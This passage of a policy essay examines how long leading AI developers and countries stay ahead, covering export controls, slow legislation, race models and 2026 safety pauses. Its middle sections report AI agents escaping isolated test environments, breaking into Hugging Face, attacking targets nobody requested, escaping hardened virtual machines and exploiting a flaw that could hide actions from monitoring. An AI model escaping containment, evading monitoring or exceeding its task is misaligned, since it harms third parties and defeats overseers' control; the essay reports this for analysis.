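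### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI handled its next big advance in hacking differently. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk, the highest in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities. On September 3 OpenAI began releasing the model without these abilities, first to selected organisations and then to paying users. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), said the public version refused advanced hacking requests.

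Anthropic withheld Mythos entirely from most customers and gave up the revenue. OpenAI can sell Astra for ordinary work, but its safeguards have to detect dangerous requests and withstand attempts to get round them. In June Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model at the level of Mythos. If Astra's safeguards prove too weak, OpenAI can at least tighten them or close accounts, which a developer can't do with an open-weight model.

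AISI later gave a better idea of what OpenAI was holding back. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a new simulated company network with modern protections and no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

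AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup mistake also let the models reach protected systems more easily than intended. So the result doesn't show that Astra could break into any well-defended company. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

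The NCSC expects open-weight models with comparable abilities during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. Counting from Astra's release on September 3, the lag would end between early January and early March. The NCSC advises organisations to install patches within hours instead of days. If an organisation still needs 45 days to install a patch, a single repair would take up a quarter to more than a third of the expected lag.

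### What a government can do with the time

Governments can use the same months to secure power grids, hospitals and their own offices. The NCSC recommends taking unnecessary systems off the internet, replacing systems that can't be patched, and rehearsing the response to a break-in. These measures remain useful after rivals catch up, although later models may find flaws that today's can't.

A country can benefit from a lead without being home to the leading company. Britain could give this warning because AISI had access to American models, including versions without safeguards. A leading country that doesn't test its companies' models might learn of a new danger no sooner than everyone else. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, urges governments to treat the new hacking abilities as an urgent national security risk.

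A government can also prepare emergency powers, such as the right to delay a release or suspend access to a model. It needs them in place before an emergency, because passing a law could take longer than the lead lasts. The United States used existing powers in this way in 2026, when, according to a statement by Anthropic, it issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of the company's later models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials can use such powers hastily or for political ends, so a law that grants them should specify what evidence officials need and how a company can appeal.

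Setting standards may give a leader influence that outlasts its lead. If foreign hospitals and banks build their systems around American models, they will probably adopt American security tests and contract terms too. Switching suppliers later would be expensive even if a Chinese model were just as good. Similarly, OpenAI's early popularity helped it keep its users after GPT-4 lost first place.

Bargaining from strength depends more on the lead itself. A leader can offer early access to its models in return for cooperation on safety or trade, but the offer is worth less each month as the other side's own models improve. It therefore makes sense to seek lasting commitments, such as inspection rights, while access is still scarce.

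### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic wants policy to give the United States a much longer lead over China than it has now. In *2028*, published in May 2026, the company estimates that American models are "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they act quickly.

In the paper's first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a major advance that year, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to write rules and secure their networks, and their advantage attracts more allies, customers and researchers. Anthropic also expects a large lead to make Beijing more willing to cooperate on AI safety.

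In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster than the United States does and sells cheaper systems abroad, so it gains power despite its slightly worse models. Anthropic worries that companies in a close race would skip safety work and that governments would be afraid to regulate them.

The paper recommends three policies to bring about the first scenario:

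- tighter controls on chips, chipmaking machines and the use of foreign data centres;
- penalties for distillation, and help for American companies in detecting it;
- support for exports of American AI.

The second scenario weakens the case for relying on a lead in models. If China can gain the advantage by adopting AI faster, a country that is 18 months ahead but slow to use its models might lose out. Anthropic accepts that the best models are not enough, and counts adoption, foreign sales and political stability as separate parts of the competition. It also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, so "locking in" a two-year lead means holding it for a while rather than gaining lasting control of the future.

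Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies, since they would hold back cheaper competitors and help it sell abroad. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of unfounded confidence and of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence. The 12-to-24-month figure deserves checking, though Anthropic's interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

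The rough calculation that converted a sevenfold compute advantage into a lead of just under nine months can serve as a check. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

| Follower's yearly growth in training compute | Follower's yearly gain in efficiency | Lead with 11 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | just under 11 months |
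| 3 times | 3 times | 13 months |
| 3 times | 1.7 times | nearly 18 months |

The first row assumes that controls change only the compute ratio. The second assumes they also slow the growth of Chinese compute, and the third adds the assumption that less copying reduces efficiency gains. Even then, a 24-month lead would need about 26 times as much compute. The lower half of Anthropic's range therefore looks possible if several policies work well together, but two years looks optimistic. A large contribution from automated research could change this in either direction.

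### Export controls

Export controls are the main tool for lengthening a national lead. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the US and its allies also restrict sales of the machines used to make them. A chip shortage slows Chinese companies' research and leaves them less computing power to serve customers. The controls on machines are meant to stop China from making up the shortage with its own chips.

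Chinese companies have found ways round the controls. According to Anthropic, US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. They can do this because American law covers selling chips but not renting them remotely.

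Washington moved to close these gaps in late 2026. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, as saying in November that support for limits was growing in Congress. On November 17 the Commerce Department announced limits on exports of advanced chips to Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* also describes four bills, which several lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill:

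- Under the AI Overwatch Act, Congress would have more say when an administration wants to loosen or tighten the controls.
- The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their advanced chips are.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines.
- The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips abroad.

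The controls have clearly limited China's supply of chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in August that its sales to Chinese data centres were near zero. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at Chinese AI companies say the chip shortage is a major obstacle.

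It is less clear that the controls have lengthened the lead in models. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average since 2023, even as the controls grew stricter. Smuggling, rented chips and distillation may have cancelled out much of the effect. Or China might have caught up without the controls, in which case they succeeded by keeping the lead at seven months. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so the steady lag fits both explanations.

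The best-known objection to export controls is that they speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips has to buy domestic ones, which gives Chinese chipmakers money and experience. Anthropic answers that the Chinese government was spending heavily on its chip industry before the controls, and that the industry still can't make the most advanced chips in large numbers.

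That answer is convincing for the next few years but less so over a longer period. A country can spend years learning to make chips before its output rises much, and Meituan has already trained a competitive model on Chinese chips. The controls could therefore lengthen the American lead until the early 2030s and shorten it afterwards. Whether that is worthwhile depends on when the lead matters most. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2028 should care much less about Chinese chip production in 2036 than someone who expects decades of gradual progress.

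### Laws and leads

A national lead of six to nine months is short compared with the time legislation takes. In June 2025, the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The governor signed it that December. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). That is more than 18 months after the legislature's vote, not counting the time lawmakers spent writing the bill.

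The European Union is slower still. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. A new law has moved these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay to December 2027 is 16 months, twice an eight-month lead. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 16-fold during that delay. Other parts of the Act began on schedule, including the first duties for makers of general-purpose models in August 2025.

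A government that waits for the leading developer to show a dangerous ability will usually be too late to pass a law before others have that ability. For example, an open-weight model may have matched Mythos by early September 2026. To have rules in force by then at the pace of the RAISE Act, lawmakers would have had to vote by about late February 2025, more than 13 months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

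Agencies can act faster than Congress, but not always by much. Nvidia warned investors in July about the proposed limits on Southeast Asia, and the Commerce Department announced them in November, at least three and a half months later. The four bills in Congress were still only proposals six months after Anthropic called for tighter controls. In that time, China could have closed most of the lead the bills were supposed to protect.

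Lawmakers can make up for some of this by passing general laws early and leaving the details to agencies. A law might require tests of every frontier model and let an agency restrict release if a model passes a stated threshold, for example by breaking into a defended network. The agency could then respond to a new result within days. But it would need staff who could run the tests and permission to see models before release, which both take time to arrange. A threshold written in 2026 might be out of date by 2028, so the agency would also need the power to revise it.

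## Do those in front spend their lead on caution?

A lead gives its holder time only if the holder slows down, and a company whose closest rival is weeks behind has strong reasons not to. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their most advanced work in 2026 for safety. OpenAI did so after its AI agents escaped from closed test environments. When Anthropic put off training its next model in November, it said no incident had prompted the delay.

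### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice as a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

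A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capability, and the leader's is higher by Δ. The follower can still win by being less careful, but if the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has to go below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake until *s* rises above

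s = Δ/e,

and this is the level the leader chooses, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. A bigger lead makes the leader more careful, and more enmity makes it less careful. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same *e*, but in this calculation it is the follower's hostility to losing that limits the leader.

To add time to the model, suppose complete safety adds 12 months to a project, so a three-month lead is a Δ of 0.25. If *e* is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means six months of precautions and a 50% chance of disaster. The follower could win by taking slightly less than three months of precautions, but its AI would then have slightly less than a 25% chance of working. The follower does at least as well by staying behind, which is worth 0.25 because the leader has a 50% chance of success and the follower values that success at 0.5.

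If the leader aimed for 60% safety, the follower would get 0.30 by staying behind and almost 0.35 by overtaking, so it would overtake. With the same three-month lead, the leader can reach only 25% safety without being overtaken if *e* is 1, but it can take every precaution if *e* is 0.25. A seven-week lead, the median stay at the top of Epoch's index, would allow about 27% safety if *e* is 0.5.

### What rivals know about each other

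Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous when teams know more. The table uses their formulas with µ = 2, which means that capabilities vary by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If taking all precautions adds 12 months, the leader of two teams is eight months ahead on average.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
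|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about its position gains little by cutting safety slightly, because the cut probably won't change who wins. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take a risk. When everyone's capability is public, two teams that are almost level both know that a small cut could decide the race. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. If *e* and µ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster with two teams is 67% when all capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

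In 2026 the capabilities of released models are nearly public, since Epoch AI, CAISI and others measure them within weeks. Judging by the race model, this could lead developers in a close race to take more risks. But secrecy also has a drawback that the race model leaves out, because a leader that doesn't know how far ahead it is can't tell how much time it can safely give up.

Armstrong and colleagues' result about knowledge covers only what teams know about capability. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind may be tempted to cut corners. Katzke and Futerman's later trust dilemma qualifies this result. In their model, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, so what the teams know about conduct matters more. Proof that a rival has slowed down gives the leader a reason to slow down too.

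The 2013 model also ends when the first team finishes, so a careful winner faces no risk from a careless team that finishes a few months later. In practice, another developer usually releases a similar AI system soon afterwards, and Anthropic relied on this point when it rewrote its safety policy.

### A promise that depends on the lead

Anthropic's original 2023 policy included a promise to pause that did not mention competitors. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

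Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24. It explained that the total risk depends on all developers. If a responsible developer paused while others continued without strong protections, it said, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

An appendix lists what Anthropic will still do, depending on its competitors. In the first case, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". For now, it defines a highly capable model as one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to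 2024 pace, into one year.

In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good. In the third case, a competitor has found a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

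Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in a close race against less careful rivals, which is probably the most dangerous situation and the one most like 2026. The first promise applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, and few companies have kept first place for long since GPT-4. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies, and it doesn't say how many months make a lead significant.

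*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a second reason for the change. The old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, because it would then have had to take very expensive measures or even pause. The new rules may have replaced this problem with a similar one, since Anthropic now has a reason not to conclude that it has a significant lead.

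Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't adopt similar rules. But he accepted that people had easily come to think the company was binding itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A critic replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic could have said so if it had meant its commitment to depend on other companies, and that the move to a conditional policy was "of course massive".

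The critic is right about the size of the change. Anthropic's argument for it is still reasonable, because a company that stops permanently while others continue does little for safety. But if every developer adopted the same appendix, each might wait for strong evidence that the others were being careful, and in a close race none would have promised to go first. Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

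In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the 2013 model, such a promise would be very valuable, because a leader can choose complete safety if its closest rival has agreed not to overtake it. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualify, and it has continued to compete with Anthropic. It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the clause.

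### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test used a software flaw to escape onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents lacked the usual safeguards because OpenAI had meant to keep them in an isolated test environment.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, OpenAI then paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described a narrower pause of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) that prepared models for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. It said the run restarted on August 28, but The Indian Express wrote in mid-September that the run was reportedly still on hold.

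The second pause followed another escape. In September a model training in an environment meant to have no internet access used a configuration error to get online and reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on October 1, eleven days after the pause began.

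OpenAI spent the pause looking for other ways its models could escape. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on October 23, describes how the company had its strongest models attack its own defences. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, which are supposed to isolate one program from another, and communicated between tasks that should have been separate. After the July escape, OpenAI had kept a few internet connections for jobs such as record-keeping. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's agents found weaknesses in almost all of them.

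The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this.

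These pauses look much more like repairs than like a leader choosing to use its lead for caution. Each followed a breach, and the second ended once OpenAI thought it had closed the gaps. OpenAI had some choice, since it could have tried to fix its systems while training continued. But it didn't use the time to study its current models at length before building better ones, which is the main thing a lead is supposed to make possible.

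One restriction outlasted the 11-day pause. OpenAI concluded that for now it should train frontier models "with no internet access", according to Business Standard. Models that can't use the live web during training may learn some tasks more slowly, so the restriction could delay OpenAI more than the pause did.

It is hard to tell whether rivals gained anything. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, the frontier moves about 0.4 points in 11 days and 0.5 in two weeks. Both are far smaller than Epoch's margin of error for a single model, so the loss wouldn't show up in the rankings. OpenAI also began releasing Astra in early September despite the first pause.

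### An extra year or two

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, a large group of agents had pursued targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

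Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models cheat and deceive, so researchers can learn from them. He believed developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time for alignment.

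He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

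Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which doesn't slow anything down but could make a slowdown easier to trust. In the second step, the leading companies would all slow down together. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. So he was not proposing that Anthropic give up its own lead, because it would keep its place if they all slowed equally.

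Karpf (2026) objects to this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He agrees that a race for market share and investors' money is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he notes that Anthropic is winning that race and was about to sell shares to the public. He doesn't think the industry should be trusted to regulate itself. A leading company does gain from rules that preserve the current ranking, which is a good reason for someone else to write the rules but isn't evidence that slowing down would be a mistake.

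Other companies welcomed the proposal. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk supported the proposal, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. In The Indian Express's account, none of them promised to slow down by a particular amount.

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The White House later accepted something closer to the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators.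 But Amodei had said that some coordination between companies would need government support, so Trump's refusal was a serious obstacle to the second step.

The evaluators' access may also be narrower than the companies first suggested. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has provided full employee-like access, because both have trade secrets to protect. Rivals are more likely to trust a slowdown if outsiders can see the work a company most wants to hide.

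Amodei wants one or two extra years, but he says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A leader that slows down gains about as much time as its lead, or somewhat more if the follower depends on copying it. The United States could therefore gain one year alone if its lead is at the top of his range, but two years would probably require China to slow down too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he repeated Anthropic's call for chip controls and measures against distillation, to keep China from overtaking the United States in the meantime.

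Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks even two years would be too little. He expects reducing the risk to a very low level to take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an agreement with China. If that failed, he would have American developers continue as slowly as they could without losing. He and Amodei agree that a lead should be used for caution but disagree about how much caution is needed.

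### Anthropic delays its next model

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident had led to the decision (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). He also said the delay will continue if the safety work isn't good enough by January.

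Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from teams that train and run models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, are now joining them. Anthropic has also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make their weights harder to steal.

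This is the clearest case in 2026 of a leading company spending part of its lead on caution. The delay is voluntary, it comes before the next model exists, and its purpose is to make that model safer. Anthropic's policy probably didn't require the delay. ABC News reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That rate may be close to the policy's threshold for a highly capable model, although the policy compares against an earlier period. But the promise to delay applies only when no competitor is near, and Amodei said American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

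Six weeks is almost as long as the median stay in first place, but only about a ninth of the shorter period that Amodei asked for in September. The delay could set Anthropic back less than it appears to, because the company can keep improving its existing models in the meantime, and a later start doesn't have to mean an equally late release. It could set Anthropic back more if the staff who moved would otherwise have made the next model much better.

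Incidents still played a large part in the delay. Amodei's case for slowing down rested partly on the Hugging Face attack, and he urged every company to act as if the attack had been its own. Public pressure had also grown as similar incidents came to light. A leader with the same lead and concerns might not have delayed anything in a year with fewer incidents.

Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. That is some evidence against the idea that a company can't afford to announce a delay, though one day's price doesn't prove that investors liked this one.

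Amodei also says that leading helps Anthropic start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that values its lead for this reason will give up a few weeks of it more readily than all of it, because it expects to lose influence over safety if it loses first place.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find this out. Deciding whether to extend the delay in January will be a smaller test of the same promise. Anthropic will have to judge its own safety work when a competitor may be about to overtake the company.

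## Why does a leader still need others to adopt its methods or to cooperate?

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which gave defenders perhaps five months before anyone could download a model as good at hacking. If a later model could help someone kill millions of people, the leader's care would protect the world only until a less careful developer had a similar model.

### When the follower arrives

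In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky says the leading AI developer faces a time limit. He guessed that two years after the leader could destroy the world, five other developers could too. The leader can't avoid this by building only a weak, safe system, because that doesn't stop another company from building a dangerous one six months later. If all the powerful developers held back together, he argues, they would only postpone the limit, because chips and algorithms would keep improving until weaker developers could build the same thing. The limit would disappear only if progress in both chips and algorithms stopped completely.

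By the measures available in 2026, two years looks generous. The leading companies are weeks apart and the leading countries less than a year.

Suppose a careless developer with AI at some dangerous level has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one has a 2% chance. If six careless developers reach that level and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. If only the leader is careful, the chance is 1 − 0.98 × 0.8⁵, or 68%. If all six are careful, it is 11%. The leader's own care lowers the risk by six percentage points, and getting the other five to be careful lowers it by another 57. Real risks wouldn't be independent, since one accident might frighten the other developers into being careful, but the leader would still gain far more from persuading others than from perfecting its own precautions.

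Karnofsky compares the situation to racing through a minefield in which one mine can kill all the racers. He thinks the outcome depends on whether careful developers can together contain the careless ones, either by keeping them from deploying dangerous systems or by limiting the damage. Careful developers can't do this by giving up AI, because the careless ones would then have the stronger systems. He suggests that they demonstrate the dangers to others, publish safety methods while guarding model weights, make deals to avoid racing, and help governments find dangerous projects. A reader replied that every company would see itself as the careful one and that it would be hard to know when to pause, and Karnofsky agreed that this was a concern.

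A leader that wants the protection to outlast its lead has four options:

1. offer others a safety method that is cheap enough to use;
2. build defences that work against anybody's AI;
3. agree limits with the others;
4. stop the others by force.

### What a follower would pay for safety

Whether others adopt a safety method depends largely on the safety tax. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and the leader offers it one of two equally effective methods. One makes the model 5% worse, meaning the tasks it can complete are 5% shorter. The other leaves the finished model just as good but adds six months of work.

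If task length doubles every four months, a 5% loss equals 4 × log₂(1/0.95) months of progress, or about nine days. The table shows how far the follower is behind the leader in each case.

| Who uses the method | Method costing 5% | Method costing six months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or both | 6 months | 6 months |
| Only the leader | 5.7 months | level |
| Only the follower | 6.3 months | 12 months |

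If the leader uses the 5% method, the follower gains only nine days by refusing it. Pressure from customers or fear of an accident could easily outweigh that gain. But if the leader uses the six-month method, the follower can catch up by refusing it. Few companies would give up that chance because a competitor asked them to.

The difference grows if every new model needs the same treatment. A loss of 5% stays at 5%, but a developer that spends six extra months on each of three models falls 18 months behind one that doesn't. Even the shorter delay matters in a very close race, since nine days is almost a fifth of a seven-week lead.

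The leader can reduce the time others need to adopt its methods. If a method took the leader six months, four of them spent finding out what works, publishing the results would let a follower adopt it in two. A leader might therefore do more good by making a known method faster to adopt than by perfecting one that nobody else will use.

Some safety methods make the product better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), which was partly safety research, described how to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. The method spread through the industry because it made language models much more useful, which probably also sped up the race.

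### Defences and force

The leader can build defences without the follower's consent, but the people at risk still have to install them. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos to repair their software, but most organisations couldn't. An engineered disease would be harder to defend against, because making and distributing a vaccine takes months even if AI designs it in a day.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect defences of this kind to be enough. He argues that the first developers of AGI have to carry out a "pivotal act" that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't advocate this, but thinks it only slightly overstates the power needed. He also says that any AI powerful enough to stop everyone else would be dangerous. On his view, the leader would have to align an extremely powerful AI before the follower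 caught up, so a year's lead would help only if the leader could solve alignment in that time.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch rejects the idea that the first company to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down the others through hacking, sabotage or threats. He still accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody will probably build an unsafe version if the world allows every project to continue.

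Most of his objections concern problems that would arise long before the attack. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, which would drive away partners and create distrust among its staff. Rivals would hear about the plan from former employees, fear for their safety and race harder. Once the company had a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them, and the AI might be deceiving them.

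Critch adds that the company doesn't have to do everything itself. Well before it has AGI, it can show influential outsiders what its models can do, and they can help regulate the technology. He thinks humanity should have a way to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but that AI companies shouldn't plan it. His later essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, argues for changing course through many acts by many institutions, which requires more coordination but carries less extreme risk.

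One commenter answered that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people who favour a pivotal act are mostly just more pessimistic about persuading global institutions to act.

The events of 2026 partly support Critch. Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face made the dangers visible to people outside the companies, and governments responded with tests, warnings and talks. But nothing governments have set up so far would stop a determined developer.

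### Who uses the technology

A leader needs others to adopt its technology as well as its safety methods. A model in a data centre doesn't make a country rich or powerful until companies, government agencies and allies use it.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that great powers rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, through their economies than by inventing them first. In the late 19th century, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy by using machine tools in one industry after another. It had trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could do this. Japan was ahead in consumer electronics and parts of chipmaking in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, which spread computers more widely. If AI follows this pattern,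 a one-year lead will matter much less than how many people can put AI to work.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also expect AI to change the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but their use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

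AI could still spread faster than earlier technologies. Electric power needed new wires and motors, whereas a better model can reach hundreds of millions of people over the internet on the day of its release. AI agents may also be able to help companies adopt AI. That would weaken Ding's argument, because a country short of engineers could get the missing skills from the agents.

Slow adoption also doesn't rule out every route to dominance. An AI company can immediately use a new model for its own research, and a government can use one for hacking without waiting for hospitals and banks to change how they work. Ding's theory is therefore a good argument against quick economic dominance but a weaker one against an intelligence explosion inside a single company.

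A follower that adopts AI faster than the leader can put the same capability to use first. Suppose the follower's model arrives eight months after the leader's, but the follower's army needs three months to put it into service and the leader's needs 12. The follower's soldiers then have the model 11 months after the leader developed its own, a month before the leader's soldiers do.

China may be aiming for this kind of advantage. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution said that Chinese policymakers' goal is to use AI across many industries and services, not to build AGI. Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute, thinks China's institutions are well suited to moving commercial technology into its armed forces. The US Department of Defense now wants to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release.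 But Dotterrer says that officers in the US Army's programme for training AI specialists have worse promotion prospects than the army at large, so the people who could do this work have a reason to leave.

China may not be as good at adoption as this suggests. Ding found in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023) that China was much weaker at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that he used to think China was better placed in the long run, partly because it was doing more to integrate AI throughout its economy. He cites a Stanford University survey in which 84% of people in China were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. But he has become more doubtful over the past year, because the gap in compute keeps widening, the Chinese economy is weak and technology companies have reason to fear the state.

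### Chips from abroad

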